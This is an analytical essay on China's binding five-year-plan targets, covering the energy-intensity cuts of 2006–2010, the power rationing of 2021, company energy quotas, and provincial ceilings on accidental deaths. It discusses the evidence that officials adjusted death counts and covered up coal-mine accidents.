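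Much of the saving was real and did not depend on switching anything off. The State Council's energy-saving plan of August 2012 reports that between 2005 and 2010 the share of coal-fired and other thermal capacity in generating units of at least 300 megawatts rose from 50 to 73 per cent, and the share of cement clinker made in modern dry-process kilns rose from 39 to 81 per cent. Local governments could not have made these changes in a few months. The saving also followed a 9.8 per cent rise in energy intensity over the last three years of the previous plan.

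The precise figure is much less certain, and nobody can say with confidence that China reached 19.1 per cent rather than 17. Intensity fell by about 4 per cent in 2010. Combined with the unrevised figures for 2006–2009, that gives a five-year fall of about 15 per cent. Revisions therefore account for roughly four points of the 19.1, several times the 0.9 points by which the country missed its target. The revisions are not necessarily dishonest, since statisticians in every country revise GDP as better data arrive, and the December 2009 revision also raised the estimate of energy use in 2008 by 2.1 per cent.

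The provinces' results are also hard to reconcile with the national one. Thirty of the 31 met their targets and 28 exceeded them, yet the country fell short. This could have happened without misreporting, because some provinces had targets well below 20 per cent, and the national ratio improves less than the provincial ones if energy-intensive provinces grow fastest. Provinces may also have overstated their GDP, which would improve their reported figures without affecting the national one. The same mismatch appeared in the first half of 2010, when at least 20 provinces reported improvements while national energy intensity rose slightly.

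The saving was spread over all five years, whereas most of it should have come in 2010 if the target had merely shifted officials' attention to the final year. On the revised figures, energy intensity fell by 2.7, 5.0, 5.2, 3.6 and about 4 per cent in the years from 2006 to 2010. Within 2010, however, intensity barely changed in the first half and must have fallen by about 8 per cent in the second. This is consistent with officials working fairly steadily until a boom, which the central government had itself encouraged, put them behind schedule and the fixed deadline left them no time to catch up. Zhengzhou Evening News blamed local governments for not having made detailed plans earlier. That may be true of some, but it is hard to reconcile with the provinces that were ahead of schedule in 2008.

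### The cuts of 2021

In September 2021 around 20 provinces restricted electricity. By then provinces had limits on total energy use as well as energy intensity, a combination officials called dual control. Carbon Brief's *China Briefing, 30 September 2021* (2021), which compares reports in the Chinese press, shows that the causes of the restrictions differed by region, although many accounts at the time blamed these targets for the whole crisis.

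| Provinces | Main cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu, Yunnan, Zhejiang | Dual-control targets | Governments ordered factories to reduce output |
| Guangdong, Hunan, Anhui | Too little power | Factories ran at off-peak hours |
| Liaoning, Jilin, Heilongjiang | Expensive and scarce coal, and a sharp drop in wind power | Homes lost electricity, reportedly without notice and for days |

The shortage arose because the state kept the price of electricity low while the price of coal rose, so power stations lost money and generated less. Low prices also gave users no reason to economise. In the first group of provinces, by contrast, governments rationed power to meet their targets even where there was enough of it, according to Shi Xunpeng, an energy researcher at the University of Technology Sydney. The difference matters for judging the targets because the most serious harm to households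 was in the north-east, where the targets seem to have played little part. Goldman Sachs estimated that the outages affected 44 per cent of China's industrial activity, but that figure includes outages from both causes, and nobody appears to have separated them.

The limit on total energy use made the targets harder to meet in a boom. A province that grows faster than expected can still improve its energy intensity, but its total energy use will probably rise even if its factories become more efficient. On 16 September, before the worst of the blackouts, the NDRC issued a plan to make dual control more flexible. A province that beat a stricter intensity target would no longer be assessed on its total. The central government would manage the energy use of important national projects itself, and provinces would have more reason to use renewable power. In October the government addressed the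 other cause of the blackouts by letting prices for coal-fired power rise by up to 20 per cent above the benchmark. It later stopped counting non-fossil energy, and then replaced the energy limits with limits on carbon.

### Whether yearly checks prevent a rush

After 2010, the usual advice was to check progress more often. In a 2011 notice, the State Council told local governments to avoid a slack start followed by a rush at the end, and ordered quarterly statistics on energy intensity and closer tracking during the year. The NDRC also began to issue warnings. In the first quarter of 2012, it gave six western and southern regions a red light and Inner Mongolia a yellow one, according to China Daily's *Six regions warned for energy overuse* (2012). Four provinces that had been on red in 2011, including Jiangsu and Zhejiang, were no longer on the red list.

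Yearly assessment had been running since 2007 and had not prevented the rush of 2010, partly because the results arrived so late. The NDRC published its assessment for 2008 in October 2009, more than nine months after the year ended. Quarterly warnings arrive sooner, but they also make officials panic sooner. In August 2021 the NDRC published a warning list for the first half of the year, with Jiangsu and Yunnan on red. Provinces rationed power in September, even though 2021 was the first year of a plan and they had more than four years to make up lost ground.

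Frequent checks limit how large a backlog can grow, but they also make officials react more drastically to bad luck. Suppose a province has to cut its energy intensity by 3 per cent a year, and an unexpected boom prevents any improvement in the first half of the second year. If its superiors insist on the yearly target, it has to cut by 6 per cent in the second half, which it can probably do only by shutting things down. If they judge it over the whole plan, it can add half a percentage point to each of the three remaining years and invest in better equipment. But the longer period also lets a mayor who is about to leave office postpone the work and blame a boom.

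It is harder to establish whether the rush now happens every December. Hebei, the province that includes Anping, beat its 2011 target by 0.03 of a percentage point, according to China Daily (2013), which suggests that officials were managing the result closely as the year ended. A proper test would check whether each province's industrial electricity use fell late in the year and rebounded in January, and compare the years before and after quarterly tracking began. Until somebody publishes such a test, the evidence for smaller yearly rushes consists mostly of narrow passes like Hebei's and the events of 2021.

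The carbon assessment that starts with 2026 is also yearly. It has an exception for emergencies, but this might not cover a boom set off by the central government's own spending, like the one that began in 2009.

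## What the targets changed and whether it outlasted each plan

Power cuts save energy only while the power is off, but officials also took steps under the 2006–2010 plan that could last longer. They closed small plants, made power stations install pollution equipment and gave energy quotas to individual companies.

### Closed plants and scrubbers

By the government's count, power companies shut about 77 gigawatts of small generating units in those five years. Small coal units usually burn more fuel than large ones for the same electricity, and owners cannot restart a demolished unit under the next plan. The closures help explain why large units grew from half of thermal capacity to nearly three-quarters, although companies were also building new large units.

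Closing outdated factories was harder. Heilmann and Melton report that local officials strongly resisted it and that the results were limited. Some closures were meant to be temporary. Eaton and Kostka describe "sleeping management", in which a local government shut energy-intensive companies and later let them reopen.

Sulphur scrubbers, which spray water and limestone through a power station's exhaust to remove sulphur dioxide, spread quickly. Official figures show that the share of thermal capacity with scrubbers rose from 12 per cent in 2005 to 83 per cent in 2010, and that national sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 14 per cent, against a binding target of 10 per cent. A scrubber can work for decades, but it uses electricity and limestone whenever it runs, so a manager can save money by switching it off. The gain lasts only if somebody keeps checking that the scrubbers are running, and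 satellite data from 2014 suggest that some plants' own readings could not be trusted.

The longer record also points to real gains. According to *China*, a World Bank history of the country's energy efficiency policy (de Gouvello, Taylor and Song 2021), steelmakers have cut their energy use per tonne by more than half since 1980, and makers of synthetic ammonia have cut theirs by 43 per cent. The history attributes these gains to the closure of especially wasteful plants, larger scale, new technology and closer attention to efficiency. Energy per tonne is a more reliable measure than energy per unit of GDP because overstating GDP does not improve it. But a forty-year trend does not show how much the 2006 targets added.

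### Quotas for the largest companies

In April 2006 five central agencies gave energy-saving targets to the country's largest industrial energy users, about 1,000 companies that had together used 47 per cent of industry's energy in 2004. Heilmann and Melton trace the idea to a 2003 trial in Shandong that combined contracts with individual companies, subsidies and evaluations. Provinces then copied the national programme. Guangdong shared the supervision of 27 national companies and set quotas for 625 others, a number that had grown to 914 by 2008. A Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory study cited by Heilmann and Melton found that the national programme had achieved 95 per cent of its five-year savings target within three years.

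Official assessments also judged the programme a success, after comparing the companies' energy use over time. That method credits the programme with everything that happened in those years. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating Conglomerates*, used a difference-in-differences design instead, which subtracts the change at similar companies without quotas:

$$\text{effect}=(R_{\text{after}}-R_{\text{before}})-(U_{\text{after}}-U_{\text{before}})$$

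*R* is the average for the regulated companies and *U* is the average for the comparison group, which came from similar industries and received quotas only in later years. The two groups had followed similar trends before the programme began.

Relative to the comparison group, regulated companies cut their energy use by about 16 per cent and their output by about 20 per cent. Their energy efficiency did not measurably improve, so most of the energy savings came from making less.

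Some of the production moved to affiliates, companies without a quota that belonged to the same groups as the regulated ones. Chen and colleagues identified these affiliates from business registration records. Their output rose by about 12 per cent, and their energy use rose too. Only affiliates in the same narrow industry as the regulated company grew, so growth across the whole group is unlikely to explain the increase. The affiliates were smaller than the regulated companies, and their growth made up about 40 per cent of the lost output.

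Unrelated competitors in heavily regulated industries also produced more, which distorted the comparison because they were the benchmark. Chen and colleagues corrected for this with a model of the whole industry. The correction reduced the estimated fall in regulated companies' output from 20 to 14 per cent and raised the estimated increase in affiliates' output from 12 to 19 per cent, which implies that competitors grew by about 6 or 7 per cent. After allowing for these shifts in production, the researchers estimate that the programme saved 4 per cent of energy use, or about 48 million tonnes of coal equivalent a year.

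The finding on efficiency is not settled. Another study matched the programme's companies with similar ones outside it and found that targeted companies invested more in equipment and became somewhat more efficient, although their profits fell by about a third. Both studies found that production suffered.

Chen and colleagues think companies avoided efficiency investments because they were slow and expensive. Coal was cheap, and a factory that runs on it usually has to buy long-lived electric machinery to become much more efficient. Managers may also have doubted that the government would stick to its energy policy. One company in the programme began replacing its old machinery in 2007 but saw no gain in efficiency until 2011, a year after the plan ended.

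The programme was also an expensive way to save energy. Chen and colleagues estimate that it was worth its cost only if avoiding a ton of carbon emissions is worth more than $161, or between $114 and $199 under other assumptions. They cite proposed values for climate damage of $51 to $125 per ton and put the local health benefits in China at only $4 to $17. They calculate that quotas for whole business groups would have saved 10 per cent more energy for the same cost, because a group could not meet its quota by moving work from one of its companies to another.

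### How much of the fall came from policy

The quotas account for only a small part of the national saving. If energy intensity had not fallen over the plan, China would have needed about 4.02 billion tonnes of coal equivalent in 2010 instead of 3.25 billion, a difference of 770 million. The 48 million tonnes that Chen and colleagues attribute to the programme are about 6 per cent of that difference.

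This is a rough comparison, and the true share may be higher. Some companies in the comparison group may have had provincial quotas like Guangdong's, which would make the national programme's effect look smaller than it was. The calculation also leaves out the closure of small plants, new standards and everything else that the target prompted. Still, most of the fall must have come from something other than the programme that officials regarded as a particular success.

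Some of the fall in energy intensity in 2006–2010 would probably have happened without a target. Wang, Zhao and Chi (2014), in *China's Energy Reduction Policy System*, note that energy intensity fell by an average of 5 per cent a year from 1980 to 2002, then rose by about a tenth in 2003–2005. Five years at the earlier rate would have produced a cut of 23 per cent, more than China achieved with a binding target. Naughton (2013), in *The Return of Planning in China*, argues that some recovery was likely after the rise, and that the fall in 2006–2010 resembled those in most earlier five-year periods. He adds that statisticians raised the figure for energy use in 2005, the baseline, by 5 per cent after the plan had started, which made the target easier to meet.

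The World Bank history treats the same turnaround as one of the clearest signs of success. It attributes the earlier falls mainly to changes in the structure of the economy, which officials could not count on repeating while heavy industry was booming. Naughton doubts the older data, because local governments hid coal output from small mines that the central government was trying to close. If those mines supplied more coal than the records show, both the earlier falls and the rise after 2002 were smaller than they looked.

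How much the target changed depends on what China would have done without it, and neither the old trend nor the bad years reliably show that. The most defensible reading is that the target helped turn a rise into a fall, though the fall was not unusually large for China. Wang and colleagues find that provinces that began with very different attitudes converged on their targets because they believed the central government was serious. But they also describe some of the provinces' work as "ceremonial implementation", which is close to box-ticking.

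### Two goals through five plans

If the targets led anyone to plan further ahead, the goals should at least have carried over from one plan to the next. The table gives the five-year cuts each plan required and the yearly pace they imply.

| Plan | Energy intensity | Per year | Carbon intensity | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006–2010 | 20% | 4.4% | no target | – |
| 2011–2015 | 16% | 3.4% | 17% | 3.7% |
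| 2016–2020 | 15% | 3.2% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 2021–2025 | 13.5% | 2.9% | 18% | 3.9% |
| 2026–2030 | about 10%, not binding | 2.1% | 17% | 3.7% |

The carbon goal has hardly changed in twenty years of plans, while the required pace of energy saving has halved. This is less of a retreat than it seems, because economic growth has also slowed. At the growth the 2006 plan expected, its target allowed energy use to rise by about 2.8 per cent a year. In 2021–2025 GDP grew by about 5 per cent a year, so the weaker target allowed a rise of only about 2 per cent a year.

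The two goals are linked, because carbon intensity is energy intensity multiplied by the carbon released per unit of energy:

$$\frac{\text{carbon}}{\text{GDP}}=\frac{\text{energy}}{\text{GDP}}\times\frac{\text{carbon}}{\text{energy}}$$

A province that cut energy intensity by exactly 16 per cent in 2011–2015 needed to cut its carbon emissions per unit of energy by only about 1 per cent to reach the carbon goal of 17 per cent (0.83/0.84 ≈ 0.99). The required cut was 3.5 per cent under the 2016 plan and about 5 per cent under the 2021 plan. Each successive plan therefore relied less on saving energy and more on replacing coal. The calculation does not work for 2026–2030 because the official definitions of energy and carbon intensity no longer cover the same fuels.

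The change matters a great deal to factory managers. A company that invested in efficient furnaces in 2011 still has lower fuel bills, but the binding target that encouraged the investment is gone. The targets now do more to favour companies that built wind farms.

### How far ahead the leadership looks

Whether binding targets lead people to plan further ahead depends on their role. National leaders, the agencies that run the system and the local officials who must meet the targets differ in how long they stay in place and in what they lose if a policy lapses.

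The carbon goal is the best evidence that national leaders can look ahead. Wen Jiabao's government introduced it, and it has stayed binding in every plan under Xi Jinping. The 2026 carbon measures tie the current plan to China's longer-running pledge on carbon intensity for 2030. From 2031, Article 9 of the measures requires the NDRC and other ministries to draw up a new national plan to control carbon emissions in the first year of every five-year period, and each province to draw up its own. The stated aim is to move gradually towards carbon neutrality, and the measures have no end date.

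Article 9 requires a new plan but does not specify how strict it must be. The national plan has to follow whatever goals the Party centre and the State Council have set for that stage, so a future leadership could fully comply with Article 9 by issuing a weak plan. Article 10 also lets the NDRC adjust the list of indicators as circumstances change.

An official in 2006 could reasonably expect a binding target to matter for ten years but not for twenty. Planners made eight indicators binding that year. All eight were still binding in some form in the 2011 plan, five in the 2016 plan, two in the 2021 plan, and only forest cover in the current one. Planners dropped some for good reasons. Medical insurance had become nearly universal, and the limit on population made no sense once leaders wanted more births. Air and water quality targets replaced the limits on main pollutants, so planners kept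 targeting pollution with different indicators.

Heilmann and Melton give a reason to expect this. They describe a five-year plan as a continual cycle of drafting, trial, evaluation and revision, with a mid-term review that begins in the third year. The government has also set aside plan objectives during economic trouble, in 1993–1995, 1997–1999 and 2008–2010. An NDRC official told them that at such times planners "sacrifice the long-term goals for the short-term ones", but try to return to the original goals when the economy recovers. The energy drive survived the 2008 crisis partly because Wen took a personal interest in it, and Heilmann and Melton warn that a leader can give few goals that much attention.

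They regard this flexibility as a strength because it helps China avoid the rigidity of Soviet planning. Hu (2013), in *The Distinctive Transition of China's Five-Year Plans*, is also favourable. In Naughton's summary, Hu argues that several rounds of consultation build a consensus behind each plan, which should make its goals harder for any one leader to abandon. Naughton replies that a consensus matters only if people expect the government to act on it, and asks how many people, halfway through the 2011–2015 plan, believed in its picture of the economy in 2015.

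A goal can also stay in plan after plan with little progress. Every plan since the mid-1990s has called for a new model of growth that depends less on heavy industry, and Heilmann and Melton concede that planning did little to bring it about. Naughton considers this a more serious failure than they do, because the energy target was meant to serve that larger aim. He thinks planners rewarded cuts in energy intensity because they could observe the cuts and divide them among factories.

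### What the agencies kept

The case for a longer time horizon is strongest for the agencies. When the 2006 plan began, the NDRC's planning department had 27 staff, four of whom checked the plans of all the provinces. Ministries worked out procedures for reporting and monitoring energy use only in 2007 and 2008. Heilmann and Melton conclude that national, provincial and city governments did not have the basic tools to run the company programme until late 2008, when the plan was more than half over.

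Later plans could build on earlier policies and institutions. *Poison or catalyst* (Zhang, Zhang and Chen, 2024) describes "Top-10,000", the successor to the company programme, which began in 2011 and set binding savings targets. Provinces and cities have technical centres and supervision agencies for energy efficiency. The World Bank history divides policy since 1980 into four blocks. The government mostly added new blocks to the earlier ones, and three were still running in 2020. *Central–Local Relations*, the introduction to a collection of studies, reports that closer ties between the environment ministry and new local enforcement agencies made it harder to fabricate information, although greater central control did not always improve environmental governance.

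Ordinary officials also provide some of this continuity. Eaton and Kostka point out that they do not rotate as leaders do, so routine work continues when a mayor leaves. Department heads do move, though: heads of provincial development commissions stayed 3.6 years on average, and heads of environmental bureaus stayed four.

The 2026 measures give the agencies more permanent work. The NDRC, the statistics bureau and the energy administration must regularly monitor each province's carbon emissions, coal and oil use, and growth in clean electricity, and warn provinces where necessary. Because of Article 9, the NDRC will also know years ahead that it must produce a carbon plan in 2031. If it prepares in time, it could avoid a repeat of 2006, when the provinces waited nearly nine months for their targets.

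An agency can last even if its results do not, however. Binding targets raised the status of the development commissions, according to Heilmann and Melton, so the commissions have an interest in keeping the system whether or not it works well. Provincial commissions and organization departments also prefer to send favorable reports upwards, and have rarely exposed local officials who manipulated data.

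### How far ahead a local leader looks

Eaton and Kostka make the strongest case that local officials' time horizons stayed short. They conducted 89 interviews in three provinces and collected career data on 898 city Party secretaries appointed between 1993 and 2011. The secretaries stayed 3.8 years on average. Nearly a quarter left within two years, and a quarter stayed for five or more. The average stay fell from 4.2 years in the 1990s to 3.3 in 2002–2011.

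Going by these figures, perhaps four in ten secretaries would still be in office at the end of a four-year project, such as the replacement of machinery that ran from 2007 to 2011. Eaton and Kostka found that leaders responded by putting money into planting trees, which quickly raises forest cover, and postponing the restructuring of local industry. In one Shandong county, leaders planned a sewage plant for every town. The head of the environmental bureau thought it would be cheaper to expand the existing plant and improve its pipes, but many new plants looked better to superiors. He expected that some towns would never finish their plants and that the next leaders would inherit the bills.

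Binding targets did not always keep work going when a mayor or Party secretary changed. Baoding, a city in Hebei, changed its Party secretary 13 times between 2000 and 2010. Departments stopped to see what each new leader wanted, and important environmental decisions could wait for months or even a year. New leaders also dropped their predecessors' projects to take credit for their own.

Longer postings seem to help. Party secretaries in Xiaoyi, a coal county in Shanxi, stayed 8.3 years on average and mayors 6.2, and a mayor usually became the next secretary. In 2002 the county decided to seek national status as a pilot for moving away from coal. It worked towards this until 2009, when it won the status and 200 million yuan from the central government. It also pressed coal companies to invest in other industries, and investors could be fairly sure that the policy would not change with the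 next leader. But this is one county, and superiors may have kept its leaders in place because they were already doing well.

Eaton and Kostka acknowledge that rotation also has advantages, since leaders bring ideas and contacts from earlier posts. Ambition does not make up for a short term, however. Geng Yanbo, who became mayor of the coal city of Datong in 2008 and insisted on a full five years, tried to rebuild its economy around tourism. The projects could cost a total of 50 billion yuan, in a city whose 2010 revenue was 14 billion, and his successors would have to deal with the debt.

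The centre tried to curb short postings with 2006 party rules requiring leaders to serve their full five years, but turnover kept rising. Annual targets were easier to enforce than full terms. An official in Chenzhou told Eaton and Kostka that some leaders set low energy targets for the start of a plan because they expected to leave before the harder years. The official said this was one reason the 2011–2015 plan put more weight on annual targets.

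Annual targets stop a mayor from leaving all the work to a successor, but they also discourage slow investments. Suppose a city must cut its energy intensity by 3 per cent a year. New machinery would bring no improvement for three years and then a cut of 12 per cent in the fourth, slightly more than the four yearly cuts combined (1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5 per cent). A mayor who ordered it would fail the first three assessments and might have moved on before the fourth, while one who shut a few production lines every year would pass all four. The 2007 scoring rules gave some credit for slow investments, but in the 2026 carbon assessment only the supporting indicators might reflect them before the main figures improve.

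The new measures could also bring back the problem that the official in Chenzhou described. Provinces draft their own targets for each year up to 2030, so a governor who expects to leave in 2028 has an incentive to propose small cuts for the first two years and large ones afterwards, unless the NDRC objects.

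## A safety target in practice: ceilings on accidental deaths

Officials meet an energy or pollution target by producing a measurable change. Safety is harder to target because success means that an accident did not happen, and a careless province can go years without a disaster. Even so, from 2004 China's central government gave each province a **death ceiling**, a yearly maximum number of reported accidental deaths. The ceilings were not among the eight binding indicators of the 2006 plan, but they worked in much the same way.

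### The 2004 programme

In January 2004 the State Council ordered safety targets at national and local level, and said that by 2020 China's safety record should match those of other middle-income countries. The target for the first year was to cut accidental deaths nationwide by 2.5 per cent. The head of the State Administration of Work Safety, the national regulator, described the measure as a response to a worrying rise in severe accidents over the preceding months.

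Each province received a ceiling on its total accidental deaths and ceilings on particular kinds, such as deaths in coal mines, on railways and in fires. Separate ceilings covered accidents that killed three or more people. Provinces could choose how to stay under their ceilings, but they had to report their deaths every quarter, and the regulator published the figures in the People's Daily next to the year's ceilings.

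In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government*, the economists Fisman and Wang (2017) collected the published figures for 2005–2012 and obtained some of the missing ones from the regulator. The table gives their averages for the eight categories with enough data. Some categories overlap, since many severe accidents happen in coal mines.

| Category | Deaths per province per year | Deaths as a share of the ceiling |
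|---|---|---|
| All accidents | 2,961 | 94% |
| Road traffic | 2,280 | 93% |
| Industry, commerce and mining other than coal | 391 | 94% |
| Coal mining | 125 | 82% |
| Railways | 105 | 80% |
| Severe accidents (three or more deaths) | 54 | 97% |
| Fire | 43 | 94% |
| Agriculture | 13 | 72% |

Road deaths, which included people who were not at work, made up nearly 80 per cent of the total. A governor worried about the overall ceiling therefore had more to gain from traffic policing than from mine inspections.

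Reported accidental deaths fell by about 45 per cent between 2005 and 2012, or nearly 8 per cent a year, three times the rate set by the first year's target.

### Just under the ceiling

Provinces rarely exceeded their ceiling for total deaths, and many finished very close to it. Fisman and Wang divided each province's deaths by its ceiling and ran the same bunching test that detected false air readings. For total deaths, the gap at the ceiling was −2.72 on the log scale, so results just under it were about 15 times as common as results just over it (e^2.72 ≈ 15). Chance would almost never produce such a gap. Every other category also had a gap at the ceiling.

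After three quarters of the year, provinces' death counts were no more likely to be just below 75 per cent of the yearly ceiling than just above it, except in coal mining. The step in the year-end figures therefore arose between October and December.

Officials really did rush to meet the energy target in 2010, and they might also have tried hard to prevent deaths in December. But they can't control deaths as precisely as they can cut energy use by switching off factories. They could shut the mines for the last week of the year, but most of the deaths were on the roads. The average province had about 250 accidental deaths a month. If accidents are independent of each other, chance alone typically moves a month's total up or down by about 16 (√250). A province that entered December on course to finish exactly at its ceiling would exceed it about half the time. To be 95 per cent sure of staying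 under, it would have to aim about 26 deaths lower. If provinces reported deaths honestly, their totals should therefore spread smoothly across the ceiling.

The step was smallest for fires and severe accidents. Fisman and Wang suggest that these are harder to conceal or reclassify. An accident that kills several people at once is likely to attract attention.

### A death on the eighth day

Officials could sometimes lower the count without concealing a death. Under the rule that the newspaper Southern Weekly described in 2007, a person badly hurt in a traffic accident counted as a road death only if they died within seven days. Later deaths were classified as natural. Officials close to the ceiling in December therefore had a reason to keep the injured alive past the seventh day. This might have saved a few people, but Fisman and Wang had only press reports of the practice and could not count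 the cases.

Deciding which deaths count as workplace deaths also involves judgement. In a 2007 note on classification, the regulator told local officials, among other things, that deaths at unlicensed firms counted. Presumably some officials had been leaving these deaths out, and the note could not legally compel them to stop.

In *Staying beneath the death ceiling*, a 2017 interview published by the American Economic Association, Fisman says that he and Wang claim only that officials found some way to adjust the numbers, not that deaths went unreported. They chose to study deaths because death counts should be harder to fudge than most results. He argues that if officials can adjust even death counts, people should worry more about measures that are easier to manipulate.

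The official figures were probably far too low before any of this adjusting began. They imply that 1.8 per 100,000 people died in workplace accidents in 2005, almost exactly the American rate, but Fisman puts a Chinese worker's risk of dying at more than ten times an American's. China's reported road death rate was about half the American rate.

A count that is always too low by the same proportion still shows the right trend. Misreporting could explain the fall after 2005 only if it got worse. If the true number of deaths had not changed, officials who counted 80 per cent of them in 2005 would have had to count only 44 per cent in 2012. Fisman and Wang cite a 2011 article in The Lancet which argued that misreporting of traffic deaths had increased since 2004.

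### How one year's deaths set the next ceiling

Even if officials could adjust the numbers, they had reasons not to report far fewer deaths than their ceilings allowed. A suspiciously low figure could attract an audit, and a good year brought a lower ceiling (the ratchet effect).

Fisman and Wang compared each ceiling with the previous year's ceiling and the previous year's deaths. When they considered the two together, the previous ceiling had little bearing on the new one. After they allowed for general differences between provinces, years and types of accident, a province that reported 10 per cent fewer deaths received a ceiling about 6 per cent lower the next year. This link was just as strong for provinces that had stayed under their ceilings as for those that had exceeded them.

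The ratchet also gave officials a reason to report extra deaths in a good year, much as some local governments in Hunan kept easy energy savings in reserve. Fisman and Wang looked for such padding in industry and commerce, the only category with figures from before 2004. Padding should have made large falls in reported deaths rarer after the ceilings came in, but falls of more than about 10 per cent made up roughly a quarter of the results both before and after. Fisman and Wang also knew of no clear case of an official inventing a death.

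Because of the ratchet, reported accidental deaths across the whole system could fall for years without anyone in Beijing setting an ambitious target. Each year's reported fall, whether real or not, lowered the next year's ceiling.

### "No safety, no promotion"

The provinces divided their ceilings among cities from 2005, and some also made local officials' promotion depend on staying within them. Guangdong adopted the first such "no safety, no promotion" rule in 2005, and 20 of the 31 provinces had one by June 2015. Because provinces adopted the rules at different times, researchers can compare results in the same province before and after it adopted the rule.

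Fisman and Wang did this for the 15 provinces that adopted a rule during the years they studied. Provinces exceeded any given ceiling about 19 per cent of the time without the rule, and about 10 percentage points less often with it. The estimate is weak, because an effect this large would appear by chance about one time in eleven (p = 0.09). Across all the provinces, including those that never changed their rules, the effect was half the size and not statistically significant.

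It is also unclear what the rule changed. Where officials met their ceilings, results looked almost the same with and without the rule, so it seems mainly to have stopped provinces from going over the line. Fisman and Wang found no significant effect when they measured how far deaths were from the ceiling instead of whether they crossed it. They raise two possible explanations. City officials whose promotion depended on the ceiling may have worked harder at road and factory safety, and they may also have become more willing to help the province adjust its figures, because city and province now wanted the same number. The data fit the second explanation at least as well as the first, since safety work should also have lowered deaths in provinces already well under their ceilings.

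### Whether anyone was safer

Fisman and Wang leave open the possibility that the programme worked. They say that many of the results between 90 and 100 per cent of the ceiling could reflect a real drop in deaths, with some adjusting at the end to ensure a pass. To tell the real drop from the adjusting, they would have needed reliable data on output or safety spending, which they did not have. They add that the central government may not have minded the adjusting if it wanted to reduce public discontent and a falling official figure did so.

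Coal mining offers the strongest evidence of real progress. According to official figures in *Uncovering coal mining accident coverups* (Yang, Krul and Sims, 2022), deaths per million tonnes of coal fell from 3.85 in 2001 to 0.08 in 2019. If the death rate had not really fallen, officials would have had to hide about 98 per cent of the deaths in 2019, even if they had hidden none in 2001. Mines almost certainly became much safer, but the ceilings were only one of many changes. From the late 1990s the government closed a great many small mines, whose death rates were reportedly almost ten times those of large state mines, so deaths per tonne would have fallen even if no surviving mine had improved.

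Who supervises the mines also seems to matter. Jia and Nie (2011), in *Decentralization, Collusion and Coalmine Deaths*, compared provinces' death rates in 1998–2000, when local governments had more control over the industry, with rates in the other years from 1995 to 2005. The final version, *Decentralization, Collusion, and Coal Mine Deaths* (Jia and Nie, 2017), reports higher death rates when control was local. Jia and Nie think local officials let mines use dangerous but profitable methods in return for a share of the gains, and in their model media exposure makes this harder. A weakness of the comparison is that, as Naughton noted, local governments around that time were hiding coal output from small mines they were supposed to close. If the mines reported their deaths but not all of their coal, deaths per tonne would look too high in the years of local control.

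In a newer method, used from 2010, higher authorities publicly listed certain accident cases and supervised how local governments handled them. Wang Fanfan (2021), in *挂牌督办改善地方安全生产治理效果了吗？*, studied 21 cities in Guangdong from 2000 to 2018 and found that this lowered deaths per unit of GDP, especially in the richer cities of the Pearl River Delta. The result depends on the cities' own death counts and GDP figures.

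The government's own documents are less positive about the worst accidents, which are the hardest to hide. In a 2011 opinion, the State Council claimed that deaths had fallen by about 10,000 a year between 2006 and 2010, but admitted that major accidents had not been effectively curbed. The Party centre and the State Council repeated the admission in a joint opinion in December 2016. Large accidents are rare enough that luck explains much of the change from one year to the next, so the failure to curb them does not prove that the reported fall in total deaths was false. Still, officials achieved least on the accidents for which the figures were most trustworthy.

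### Cover-ups in the coal mines

Some deaths were hidden rather than reclassified in the way Fisman describes. Yang and colleagues collected 180 cases of coal mine cover-ups, involving 1,053 deaths, from official investigations, court judgments and newspapers. In 153 cases, people hid the accident completely. In the other 27, they reported the accident but left out some of the dead. These accidents averaged about 13 deaths, compared with 4.5 for those hidden completely.

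A 2007 rule explains why some deaths went unreported. It sorts accidents into four classes, and a higher class brings in investigators from a higher level of government. Injuries and financial losses can also raise the class, but the table uses only deaths.

| Deaths | Who investigates | Cover-ups found | Officials involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 3 | County | 74 | 7% |
| 3 to 9 | City | 74 | 16% |
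| 10 to 29 | Province | 27 | 33% |
| 30 or more | State Council | 5 | 80% |

The consequences of an accident rise sharply at each class boundary. In 25 of the 27 cases where people left out some of the deaths, the false toll put the accident one class lower, and in the other two, two classes lower. An explosion at the state-owned Babao mine in Jilin killed 36 people in March 2013, but the first report gave 29. An accident in Lianyuan, Hunan, killed ten people in 2017, but the report gave nine. The yearly ceilings could not have produced this pattern, because reporting 29 deaths instead of 30 lowers a province's annual count by only one.

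On 14 July 2008 a blast at the Lijiawa mine in Hebei killed 34 miners and a rescuer. Mine officials hid the disaster from the public for 85 days by moving the bodies, destroying evidence and paying journalists 2.6 million yuan. The authorities later charged 48 officials and ten journalists with taking bribes. A death toll that high would have brought in the State Council's investigators and counted against Hebei's ceilings for coal mining, severe accidents and total deaths. Nothing on record shows which of these consequences the officials feared, or whether the bribes alone were enough to make them help hide the deaths.

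Owners could often buy the silence of families too. After an accident killed three miners at the Baiyun mine in Hunan in 2013, the owner offered 1.3 million yuan for each victim, about twice the national compensation standard. He paid a million at once and promised the rest in two parts, after one month and after five, if the accident stayed secret. The families declared that the men had died of a stomach illness. Owners' willingness to pay such sums also led to a new crime, in which miners murdered a fellow worker, staged an accident and demanded money from the owner to keep quiet. Newspapers have reported at least 144 such cases over two decades.

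About a quarter of the cover-ups came to light within two days, when rescuers might still have saved someone. One in twenty took more than a year. Yang and colleagues consider the punishments lenient because investigators closed or suspended the mine in only 11 per cent of the 80 cases with an official report. But investigators fined the company in 84 per cent of those cases and referred people for prosecution in 61 per cent, so "lenient" seems too strong for the treatment of individuals. A mine owner deciding whether to report an accident also has to weigh the chance of being caught, which these figures cannot show.

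The 180 cases are only the ones that were exposed, and the sources before 2010 are patchy. They account for few deaths compared with the roughly 26,000 coal-mine deaths that provinces reported between 2005 and 2012, by Fisman and Wang's figures. But the true number of concealed accidents is unknown, and searching harder turns up more. The mine safety authorities uncovered 16 cover-ups in 2005 and 89 in 2006.

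### Concealment without a ceiling

Officials were hiding accidents before the ceilings existed. When 81 miners died in a county in Guangxi in July 2001, local officials joined the mine's owner in covering up the accident, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Safety Challenges in China’s Coal Mining Industry*. The county head had taken 3.21 million yuan in bribes over the previous two years. In 2002 a mine in Shanxi reported eight deaths in an accident that had killed 30.

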